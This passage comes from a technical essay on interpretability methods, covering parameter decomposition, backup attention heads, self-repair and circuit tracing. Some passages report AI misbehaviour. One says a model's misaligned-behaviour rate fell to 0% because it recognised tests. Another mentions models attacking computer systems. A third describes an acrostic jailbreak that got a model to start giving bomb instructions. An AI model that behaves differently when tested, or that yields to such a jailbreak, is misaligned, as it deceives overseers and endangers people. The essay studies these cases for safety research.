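| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire left the shared expert untouched. When that expert's neurons are counted, the Qwen model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the active neurons had been ranked together, 12% would have been enough.

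Leaving out inactive components doesn't by itself make an explanation of a large model short enough to read, because the explanation can still have 286,000 parts. Leaving them out helps much more when the question is narrow. For example, about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard benchmark of subject–verb agreement.

Redundancy can also make components look irrelevant when they are not. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a score, and the model answers correctly if the total is above 5. Removing any one of them leaves 9, so a test that removes neurons one at a time and checks the answer would classify all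 ten as irrelevant. Yet removing five would make the answer wrong. Goodfire's experiment avoids part of this problem by removing all the weak activations together, but a strong neuron could still compensate for the loss of a weak one. Because of such concerns, Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter rule, omitting components only if any combination of them can be removed.

### Narrower aims at DeepMind and Anthropic

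Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks, mostly for practical reasons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that Google DeepMind's team gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. They write that this goal still seems far out of reach and that the field's useful results came from very incomplete understanding.

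Their main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They needed to find one direction that was active during the tests, but didn't need to catalogue everything else in the model.

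The DeepMind team also regrets how it measured progress in its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a longer list of features with few active at a time. The team tried to reduce the error in reconstructing the activations, but Nanda and colleagues say they could not tell how small the error had to be or what a smaller one would let them do. They now recommend choosing a concrete task that shows whether an explanation is good enough, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. By that standard, leaving out a component matters only if it makes performance on the task worse.

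A year later Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Another is that models have done things their developers did not want, including attacking real computer systems, and researchers need to find out why.

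An investigation of that sort fits the view that inactive components can be left out, because it concerns a particular run, and a component that did nothing in that run usually can't have driven the model's decision. But Lindsey also wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will shape future models, and a record of what was active on past inputs may not be enough for that.

Neither team's argument shows that inactive components aren't part of the mechanism. A researcher could believe that r belongs in any true account of the network and still decide that time is better spent on something else. Nanda and colleagues say they don't consider ambitious reverse-engineering useless and can't rule out that it would work with more time and investment.

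### The reply from unexpected behaviour

The main objection is that safety researchers care most about behaviour that nobody has seen yet. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) notes that an early motive for mechanistic interpretability was to find harmful behaviour before it appears in use. For that purpose, an explanation has to predict what a model does in new situations, and a small average loss on familiar text is weak evidence that it can. testingthewaters would like the same tests run on nonsense, on prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, on odd tokens that make models misbehave, and on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

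A component that is inactive on ordinary text could be the one that activates on such inputs, as r does at 6. Leaving out inactive components would then remove the parts most relevant to the danger, yet make the account look better because it is shorter.

Defenders of the view can accept all this and study a wider range of inputs. If a component fires on nonsense or on attempts to bypass safeguards, they can include it in their account of how the model handles those inputs. This works for every kind of input that testingthewaters lists, because someone has already thought of each one. But researchers can't deliberately include a trigger that nobody has thought of, so they would have to learn what an inactive component does without waiting for an input that makes it fire.

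## The view that inactive components must be removable in any combination

A researcher can learn very little from an inactive component's activation, but the component's weights are there whether or not it fires. Parameter decomposition therefore decomposes the weights rather than the activations. Its developers, first at the safety organisation Apollo Research and later at Goodfire, agree that most of a network is inactive on any one input and that an account of that input can leave the inactive parts out. But they set a stricter test for calling a part inactive. Removing it must make no difference, whichever other inactive parts are removed with it and however much of each is removed.

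### Splitting the weights into pieces

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the first version of the method, which treats a network's weights as one long list of numbers and writes it as a sum of other lists of the same length. Their example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may belong to many neurons in several layers, but Braun and colleagues expect a single direction in the space of possible weights to hold the fact. Changing the weights along that direction should change the output on text that uses the fact, and removing the direction should have no effect on other text.

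Parameter decomposition methods aim to split a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with only a few needed on any one input. Later versions split each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece reads a single direction V in the incoming activations and writes to a single direction U, so its output is U multiplied by the dot product of V with the activations.

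The earlier layer whose activations a and b are equal on all the studied inputs shows what a good split can do. Suppose the layer computes 1,001a − 1,000b. At a = b = 3 this is 3,003 − 3,000 = 3, and both weights are essential. But the same weights are also a sum of two pieces:

(1,001, −1,000) = (1, 0) + (1,000, −1,000).

The first piece passes on a, and the second is the inactive component from before, 1,000 × (a − b). On the studied inputs, the second piece contributes nothing, so the first produces the entire output.

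### From joint removal to removal in any combination

The January 2025 version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate how much each piece affected the output. It kept the k pieces with the highest estimates, ran the network on those alone, and adjusted the pieces until the output matched that of the original network. A piece was therefore inactive if it fell outside the top k, and the method always removed all the inactive pieces at once.

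Removing components together is too weak a test of whether they are inactive, because their contributions can cancel. Suppose someone splits the same layer into three pieces, (1, 0), (1,000, 0) and (0, −1,000). At a = b = 3 they contribute 3, 3,000 and −3,000, so removing the last two together leaves the sum unchanged, although removing either one alone changes it by 3,000.

| Pieces kept | Output |
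|---|---|
| All three | 3 |
| First only | 3 |
| First and second | 3,003 |
| First and third | −2,997 |
| First and half of the second | 1,503 |

Removing the second and third pieces together changes nothing, so the joint test counts both as inactive, but removing only one would badly distort the layer's output. Under the stricter rule both are important, so this split needs three pieces on every input where a and b are equal and nonzero, while the earlier split needs only one. Since the method favours splits with few important pieces, the stricter rule pushes it towards merging the cancelling pair into a single piece that has no effect.

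Gradients have a related weakness, because they only test very small changes. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, April 2025) still relied on them. Its method looks for directions in weight space from which it can reconstruct each input's gradient, and assumes that changing the weights along uninvolved directions does not change the output.

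In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey dropped both the gradients and the top-k rule in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They redefined an unimportant piece as one that can be removed to any degree, along with any selection of the other unimportant pieces, without changing the output. They also had practical reasons for changing the method, since each piece in the first version took up as much memory as the whole network and the results depended heavily on guessing the right k in advance.

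### Causal importance and masks

Each piece has a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which can differ for every token. A piece with g = 0 should be removable to any extent, and one with g = 1 must stay whole. To test this, the method multiplies each piece by a mask

μ = g + (1 − g)s,

where s can be any number from 0 to 1. The mask therefore lies somewhere in the range [g, 1]. If W is the original matrix, the masked one is

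W′ = Σ μ_c U_c V_cᵀ + μ_Δ Δ, where Δ = W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ.

The remainder Δ is whatever the pieces fail to capture. Its importance is always 0, so its mask can take any value from 0 to 1. The reconstruction loss is the average over inputs of

D(f(x | W), f(x | W′)),

where f(x | W) is the network's output on input x with weights W, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Ideally the loss would be close to 0 for every possible choice of masks.

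There are too many choices to try them all, so a second neural network learns to predict g from the activations. Setting g to 1 everywhere would minimise the reconstruction loss, so training also penalises high values of g.

The June 2025 version draws each mask at random from [g, 1]. If both cancelling pieces in the example have g = 0, the layer's output is 3 + 3,000(μ₂ − μ₃). Random masks make this wrong by 1,000 on average, so the problem is immediately apparent. They are much less effective at detecting many small errors that offset each other. Suppose 200 pieces have g = 0, and 100 of them add 0.1 to the output while the other 100 subtract 0.1. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.4, but keeping all the pieces that add and removing all those that subtract shifts it by 10.

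In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added adversarial masks. An optimiser adjusts s in steps to maximise the reconstruction loss, and training then adjusts the pieces and their importances to reduce it. They report that without this step, an adversary could find masks that made the output worse than random.

On inputs from 0 to 5, this rule agrees with the previous view that an account can omit the outgoing weight of r. But if the −5 in ReLU(x − 5) could also be removed, removing it at x = 3 would make r equal 3 and the output 33. The −5 would therefore count as important, and an account of x = 3 would have to include it because it keeps r off, even though the account could omit what r does when it is on. The two 2025 versions do not split constants like −5, but a negative weight can keep a neuron off in the same way.

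### A lookup table that passes the weaker test

Bushnaq and colleagues defend the strict rule with a hypothetical decomposition unrelated to how the network works. For each input, the decomposition includes a component that gives the right output on that input and is labeled important only there. One more component, which is never labeled important, makes the total correct.

For example, the tiny network y = wx + c, with w = 2 and c = 0, doubles its input. The studied inputs are 1, 2 and 3.

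| Piece | w | c | Important on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | x = 1 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | x = 2 |
| Third | 0 | 6 | x = 3 |
| Last | 2 | −12 | no input |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | |

The pieces add up to the true weights, and the network gives the right answer on each of the three inputs when only the piece that matters for that input is switched on. But the first three pieces only store answers, and the doubling is in the remaining piece, which supposedly never matters. The decomposition does not explain the output at x = 4. The strict test rejects it because the second piece should make no difference at x = 1, but switching it on there changes the output from 2 to 6.

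The same property is meant to let researchers combine explanations of single inputs. Suppose a set of pieces S₁ explains the output on x₁ and a set S₂ explains the output on x₂. Any piece in S₂ but not in S₁ is unimportant on x₁, so the rule allows it to stay at full strength there. A network built from S₁ and S₂ together should therefore give approximately the right output on both inputs. In principle, researchers could keep merging sets until they had explained a whole behaviour, and eventually the whole network. The lookup table fails at the first merger, because its first two pieces together output 6 on both x = 1 and x = 2.

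Some evidence suggests that the rule discourages lookup tables in practice. A method that was inventing narrow pieces should use more of them when given room for more. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which replace an MLP with a wider layer of rarely active units, used nearly all the units they were given.

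A second comparison is less convincing. Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest run had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57% for one kind of transcoder, but pieces from different runs don't match closely in general. Across random seeds, the average similarity between a piece's write direction and its best match was 0.48, where 1 means identical, while ordinary transcoders reached 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. This would be the same sort of tie that exhaustive searches found in the XOR networks.

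### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

The main experiment used a four-layer language model trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. By the end, 9,972 were alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. At an average position, 205 pieces, or 2.1% of those alive, have an importance above 0.

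The table gives the model's loss on new text under different masks, with the remainder left out. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model itself had used when it reached the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces whole | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks from [g, 1] | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
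| Only pieces with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each piece multiplied by g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The unimportant pieces contribute to the model's predictions, though little at any one position compared with the 205. The loss rises from 2.72 with all the pieces to 2.84 when random masks remove about half of each unimportant piece, and to 2.94 when all of them are removed, leaving only the pieces above 0. At 2.94, the typical probability of the correct next token is about a fifth lower than in the original model.

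Adversarial masks do far more damage, and the damage depends on how long the optimiser searches.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is much worse than this uniform model, even though the optimiser can only alter pieces, or parts of pieces, that the method scored as unimportant.

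The choice of test also changes how long an explanation is. Given the start of a mathematical expression, "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces behind this prediction by removing everything else at once, and found a graph of 14 pieces that still predicted the bracket. The same graph failed completely under adversarial masks. A search with adversarial masks kept 162 pieces for the model's weaker prediction of a bracket straight after "u".

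### How much robustness to ask for

Bushnaq and colleagues would like their decomposition to be more robust than this, but they don't want it to withstand every possible mask. A network in superposition can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and the circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little noise. The 200 small pieces from the earlier example behave like this noise. Their contributions normally cancel, but an adversary can shift the output by 10 by removing all the negative ones. To rule this out, the method would have to count most of the 200 pieces as important on every input, so the account would no longer be short.

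They suggest asking instead which removals someone might want to make. An engineer who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology, for instance, would remove pieces that matter only on biology texts and would need the model to work normally on everything else. This selection is very unlikely to line up with the noise on an unrelated input, and if it did, only that input would be affected. Bushnaq and colleagues worry more about selections that do damage on many inputs, so in evaluation they make the optimiser use one setting of s for each piece across a whole batch of 128 texts.

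Requiring the masks to work on 128 texts at once is sensible, but it makes the figure of 40 harder to explain away, because noise peculiar to a single text can't account for the damage. The optimiser may still have exploited quirks of that batch, and trying the same masks on fresh texts would show whether it had. The test may also be stricter than necessary, which would explain part of the damage, because the optimiser can remove two rank-one pieces separately even when they belong to one larger mechanism.

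Bushnaq and colleagues say that unused circuits contribute slightly to the output, so leaving them out makes the description much shorter but less accurate. They also say they don't know how robust a decomposition must be before explanations of single inputs can be safely combined. Until someone works that out, the argument for combining them is still a reason to want a robust decomposition, but the 2026 decomposition may not be robust enough.

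### Larger models

The strict rule has not yet produced good results on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the adversarial method to one weight matrix in each of three models. They asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five texts, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

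| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial decomposition | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| The same, also trained to match the matrix's own output | 43% | 25% | 24% |
| The second method without the masked reconstruction loss | 28% | 30% | 27% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Their own method ties each piece to a feature of the activations and does not require inactive pieces to be removable in any combination. When they dropped that requirement from the adversarial method, the pieces became harder to recognise in GPT-2 and slightly easier to recognise in the larger models. Edits to the weights also became less precise in most comparisons. Adding a random-mask version of the requirement to a transcoder made its units much harder to recognise in GPT-2 and Qwen.

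These results count against the current training method more than against the definition. The odd-one-out test measures whether a piece has a recognisable theme, not whether it can be removed safely. Cao and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty for the adversarial method on all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues describe that penalty as one of the settings that most needs tuning. Cao and colleagues still think the requirement is valuable because it should let researchers edit pieces independently, but they doubt whether pieces that meet it can be obtained.

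### Weights that the training data never use

A piece counts as important only if removing it changes the output on some of the data. If a mechanism is never active on the data, masking it does not change the output, so the reconstruction loss provides no incentive to isolate it. Its weights can stay in the remainder, which is unimportant by definition. Because the 2026 method also penalises a large remainder, some of these weights may instead end up in the 28,940 pieces that are not alive, or in untested parts of the live pieces.

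The last possibility is easy to see in the two-unit network. The output weights on m and r are (1, 10). On inputs from 0 to 5, where r is 0, two different splits work equally well:

(1, 10) = (1, 0) + (0, 10)  or  (1, 10) = (1, 5) + (0, 5).

On inputs 0 to 5, each split needs only its first piece, and no experiment on those inputs can favour either split. At x = 6, where m = 6 and r = 1, the first piece gives 6 in one split and 11 in the other, while the network's output is 16.

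Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, ran into this problem while looking for the pieces of a 12-layer language model behind two completions, "np" after "import numpy as" and "pd" after "import pandas as". When they decomposed the model on these two prompts alone, the pieces reproduced both completions, but removing any of them badly disrupted the model's output on ordinary text. The prompts had not constrained what the pieces did in other directions.

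They solved this by also training on ordinary text, with the remainder fully switched on for that text. This produced 248 pieces. Removing the pieces specific to one completion erased that completion, and the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. Any mechanism that never acts on the two prompts goes into the remainder undivided, which is harmless when the question is only about those prompts.

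A decomposition on general text is meant to cover everything the model does, but that text is only a sample. Suppose a model has learned a harmful response to a trigger phrase that never occurs in the data used for the decomposition. Nothing in that data would lead the method to score the mechanism as important. An account built from the important pieces would then omit it, even though the pieces and the remainder still add up to the model's weights. This is an inference from how the method assigns importance, since none of the experiments above planted such a trigger and looked for it.

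Training should still favour finding a mechanism that is merely rare, because both the error from missing it and the penalty for including it arise only where it acts. But each training batch in the 2026 experiment had 32,768 positions, so a mechanism used at one position in a million would appear about once in 30 batches. It would also be close to the cut-off for counting as alive. Bushnaq and colleagues generated labels only for the 10,000 most frequently active pieces because rarer ones gave too few examples to label reliably.

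Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that redundancy can hide a mechanism even when it is active on the data. In the network that computes A OR B from two copies of X, a decomposition can mark A as important and B as unimportant. B can then be partly or fully removed, because A always stays intact. The strict rule therefore lets an account omit a working duplicate as well as a standby component.

One way to avoid overlooking idle weights is to split the matrices without running the network. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites each matrix as a set of units with few incoming and outgoing connections, and one variant finds useful units from the stored weights alone. Such a method treats the weights of r like any others. But without data, it cannot determine whether an idle connection is a rare mechanism or an interference weight, which exists only because the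 model has limited space.

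## The view that silent and standby components are part of the mechanism

Parameter decomposition can leave out a backup component, one that would take over if another failed, because it never removes the component being backed up. On a third view, backups belong in the account because how a network works includes what it would do if part of it were missing. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Aaron Mueller gives another reason to look for them. Researchers who test components one at a time will systematically miss redundant causes, which can include the components that are actually producing the network's output.

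### Two rocks and one bottle

Most intervention experiments rely on counterfactual dependence. An event E counterfactually depends on an event C if E happens when C does and would not have happened without C. The philosopher David Lewis based a theory of causation on this idea in 1973. In ablation, the experimenter applies the idea directly by removing a component and calling it a cause if the output changes.

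The test fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough to break it, the breaking is overdetermined. It depends on neither throw, because the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, the case is one of preemption. The breaking still doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

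Mueller expects redundancy to be common in neural networks because a layer has many neurons working in parallel. Either of two neurons might be enough to push a later unit close to its maximum. Suppose the later unit computes σ(5(a₁ + a₂) − 2), where a₁ and a₂ are the two neurons' activations and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. If both activations are 1, the output is almost 1. Setting one activation to 0 lowers the output only to 0.95, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.12.

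The two neurons may have different functions on other inputs. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a model predict the names of countries. They may be interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but more varied text would reveal their different functions. Mueller also warns that the missing components may not be a random sample, since models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

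### A main unit, a standby unit and a rare unit

The two small networks from earlier sections can be combined into one:

m = ReLU(x),  b = ReLU(x − m),  r = ReLU(x − 5),  y = m + b + 10r.

The table shows what happens at x = 2.

| Intervention | m | b | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove m | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove b | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove m and b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

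Removing m, b or r alone leaves y at 2, so someone testing one component at a time would conclude that none of the three matters, even though m supplies the entire output. This is preemption, because m acts and keeps b from acting. Mueller writes that simple ablations would find the first cause in such a case and miss only the second. That is true if the backup is partial, but with a complete backup such as b, single ablations miss both causes.

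The network also shows that counterfactual dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. Changing m changes b, and changing b changes y, but removing m doesn't change y. Mueller illustrates this with another of Hall's examples, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

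A search that keeps only components with a clear effect on the output can therefore miss intermediate steps. Mueller found an example in Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature that promotes the next item, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as the metric instead of the output. This revealed features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The search also found features for bracketed citations, which may reflect the sample of text more than how the model counts.

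### Actual causes

*The Hydra Effect* asks which component is responsible for an output when another would have replaced it, and suggests that the theory of actual causality might help. Joseph Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed this theory to handle cases such as preemption. In a version that Halpern published in 2015, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

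1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. For some other value x′ and some set W of other variables, the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x′ and every variable in W had kept its actual value.
3. If X is a group of variables, no smaller part of the group meets the second condition.

If W is empty, the second condition is ordinary counterfactual dependence. The definition handles preemption by allowing W to include other variables. At x = 2, let W contain b, whose actual value is 0. Setting m to 0 while holding b at 0 gives y = 0, so m = 2 is an actual cause of y = 2. In the story of the two rocks, the corresponding fact to hold fixed is that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

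The result is different for overdetermination. In the network that computes A OR B from two copies of an input, suppose both copies are 1. Setting A to 0 while B keeps its actual value of 1 leaves the output at 1, so A alone is not a cause. A and B together are a cause, and each is part of it.

The hard part is choosing W. Holding every other component at its actual value measures a component's direct effect on the output but misses any effect it has through other components. If m took its value from an earlier unit, freezing m would make that unit look irrelevant. With k other components there are 2ᵏ possible choices of W, and the definition requires only that at least one of them works.

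The definition also counts silent components as causes. If b had been 1 at x = 2, y would have been 3, so b = 0 meets the second condition with W empty. So does r = 0, because setting r to 1 would have made y equal 12. By this reasoning, b = 0 and r = 0 both helped to cause y = 2.

This result depends on how we describe the outcome. If the outcome is "y is at least 2", raising b or r can't undo it, so neither b's silence nor r's silence is a cause, but m is still a cause. Similarly, a silent neuron in a language model might be a cause of the exact score for "Mary" without being a cause of the model choosing "Mary". The result also depends on allowing b to be 1, a value that only an experimenter can give it, and whether that is fair is a separate dispute.

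Philosophers disagree about whether an absence can cause anything. If a plant dies after a gardener fails to water it, Lewis would count the gardener's failure as a cause. Helen Beebee would not, partly because the same reasoning applies to everyone else who didn't water the plant, though she accepts that absences can feature in causal explanations. Her worry is acute for large networks. In an OPT layer where 70% of the neurons never fire, Lewis's view would make every silent neuron that could have shifted the output a cause of the output's exact value.

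### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented standby components are the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Of the heads that had then begun to write the name directly to the output, it labels the top eight as backups.

These eight heads behave differently from one another before the removal. Four closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first mention of the person who gives the drink, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. "Backup" therefore describes how they behave after the removal, but little of how they normally behave.

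Gong and colleagues ran what amounts to Halpern's test on these heads, with the backups as W. With the backups frozen at their normal outputs, removing the three name movers lowered the margin between the right and wrong names by about 0.85, compared with 0.28 for ordinary removal, which leaves the backups free to change. However, the backups were already active in the normal run, where they contributed 0.57 directly to the margin. Their direct contribution rose to 1.68 after ordinary removal.

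To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads. They rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the small network, removing b changes y by 0 while m is present and by 2 once m is gone. The difference is the interaction between the two:

(effect of removing both) − (effect of removing m) − (effect of removing b) = 2 − 0 − 0 = 2.

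If the experimenter removes several main components, a candidate's effect changes by the sum of its interactions with every non-empty subset of them. Comparing the candidate's effect with and without those components therefore measures only the total of these interactions.

The ranking put a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, against 50% by chance. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the rate was only about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much the model is disrupted. Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24 on a test that removes the name movers.

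The evidence from other tasks is weaker. In 11 of 12 further cases, heads whose effects grew more also tended to do more of the repair, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. In eight other models, heads chosen by this method completed a circuit better than random heads did, and in five of the eight they also did better than each model's next-best heads of the same type, which is a stronger comparison.

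### How much later layers repair

*The Hydra Effect* looked for the same behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. The study replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. Afterwards, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's preferred answer, and some late MLPs that normally lower that answer's score lowered it less. These responses were strongest when the replaced output came from a middle layer, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score.

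*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2. It is unclear why a model would otherwise learn self-repair, since it never loses an attention layer in ordinary use. *The Hydra Effect* conjectures that training may occasionally break components and so favor models that can compensate.

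Rushing and Nanda propose instead that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the output of the first to do it may keep later ones from doing it too. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers do move names in other kinds of text. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the main name movers normally read, the backups began copying names on this task too. This resembles preemption between components that all have ordinary uses. The explanation doesn't seem to apply everywhere, because the heads that pass information from one token to the next showed little sign of being repaired.

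Rushing and Nanda also measured self-repair on a million tokens of ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the removed head's direct contribution. If the head contributed 0.5 but the logit fell by only 0.2, later parts of the model repaired the other 0.3. On some tokens the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair involves no backup at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it, and nothing else responds, then

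change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

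### Components that ease off

A later component can also appear to make up for a loss by subtracting less than before, without any component switching on. Suppose one component adds 10 to a score and a later one subtracts 70% of whatever the first adds, so their net contribution is 3. Removing the first component lowers the score by 3 instead of 10, because the second then subtracts nothing.

This explains part of the repair in the indirect-object circuit. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two heads that normally lower the score of the correct name accounted for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers were removed.

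Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent backups work this way. They tested how four language models judge statements true or false, and described a component's contribution E to the right answer by a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the main components carry no true-or-false signal, and −1 when they carry the opposite signal. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the normal run and 1 when there is no signal. The same rule applies throughout, though an experimenter who saw only those two values might think the component had switched roles.

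Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the results at three values of λ also predicted the results at two values in between fairly well. These components all came from one task, so the results don't rule out a sudden switch in other tasks.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right about most cases, self-repair is weaker evidence for the third view than it first seems. A component that opposes the answer in the normal run is active, so an account limited to active components can include it. The measurements still show that removing one component doesn't reliably show what it was contributing.

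### Features that matter because others suppress them

Silence can also matter in an intact model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's method for drawing a graph of the steps behind a single output. They replace a model's MLPs with a larger set of features, up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, of which about a hundred are active at each token. The strength of a link from one feature to another is

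activation of the first feature × weight between the two.

An inactive feature has an activation of 0, so all its outgoing links are 0 and the graph leaves it out. The open-source library *circuit-tracer*, which implements the method, computes effects only for features with non-zero activations.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that leaving inactive features out of a graph can hide the reason for a response. When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball" because features for familiar people suppress this group. When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model replies that it doesn't know because the group stays active. An explanation of the "Basketball" answer has to mention the suppressed features, but they are absent from that answer's graph.

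Anthropic's researchers tested this by activating the features for known answers on the question about Batkin. The "can't answer" group stopped activating, and the model named a sport, apparently at random. The researchers needed much stronger activations than the model normally produces, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The same gap appeared when the researchers studied an attempt to get round the model's safeguards. The user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase and asked how to make one. The model spelled out the word and began giving instructions before it refused. The graphs showed how the model produced each word, but not why the features that lead to a refusal had not activated sooner. When the researchers switched on a feature for bomb-making requests as soon as the word appeared, they could make the model refuse at once.

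It is hard to know which of the millions of inactive features to examine. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" group by comparing prompts about known and unknown people and looking for features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. They also suggest looking for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. Reading the weights directly would not solve the problem, because researchers need some way to discard interference weights. An obvious filter, which discards links between features that never fire together, would also discard any link through which one feature always prevents another from firing.

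### Removing active components and activating silent ones

Mueller recommends testing components both by removing active ones and by injecting high activations into inactive ones. A component belongs in the causal graph if removing it weakens the behaviour or injecting activity into it produces the behaviour.

The next table shows the value of y after each of several tests on the small network at x = 2. Any value other than 2 means that the test has detected the component.

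| Test | m | b | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the component alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove it after removing m | | 0 | 2 |
| Remove it while holding b at 0 | 0 | | 2 |
| Copy in its value from x = 7 | 7 | 2 | 22 |
| Raise its activation by 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Comparing inputs finds r but not b, because b is 0 on every input. Searching for components one ablation away from activity finds b but misses r, because r depends only on x. Raising the activation finds all three.

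That last test may pick out too many components, because nearly every neuron in a transformer writes to the residual stream and a large enough injection will often change the output. The test shows that a component can affect the behaviour, but many interference weights can too. Mueller acknowledges a trade-off between finding every relevant component and keeping the account short, and recommends more varied data to filter out components that matter only on a few inputs.

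Testing combinations is more selective, but the number of tests grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. A blind search for the three name movers would have to consider every set of three. Once a researcher knows those three heads, the method of Gong and colleagues needs only two tests for each of the other 141.

### Whether redundant causes stay visible

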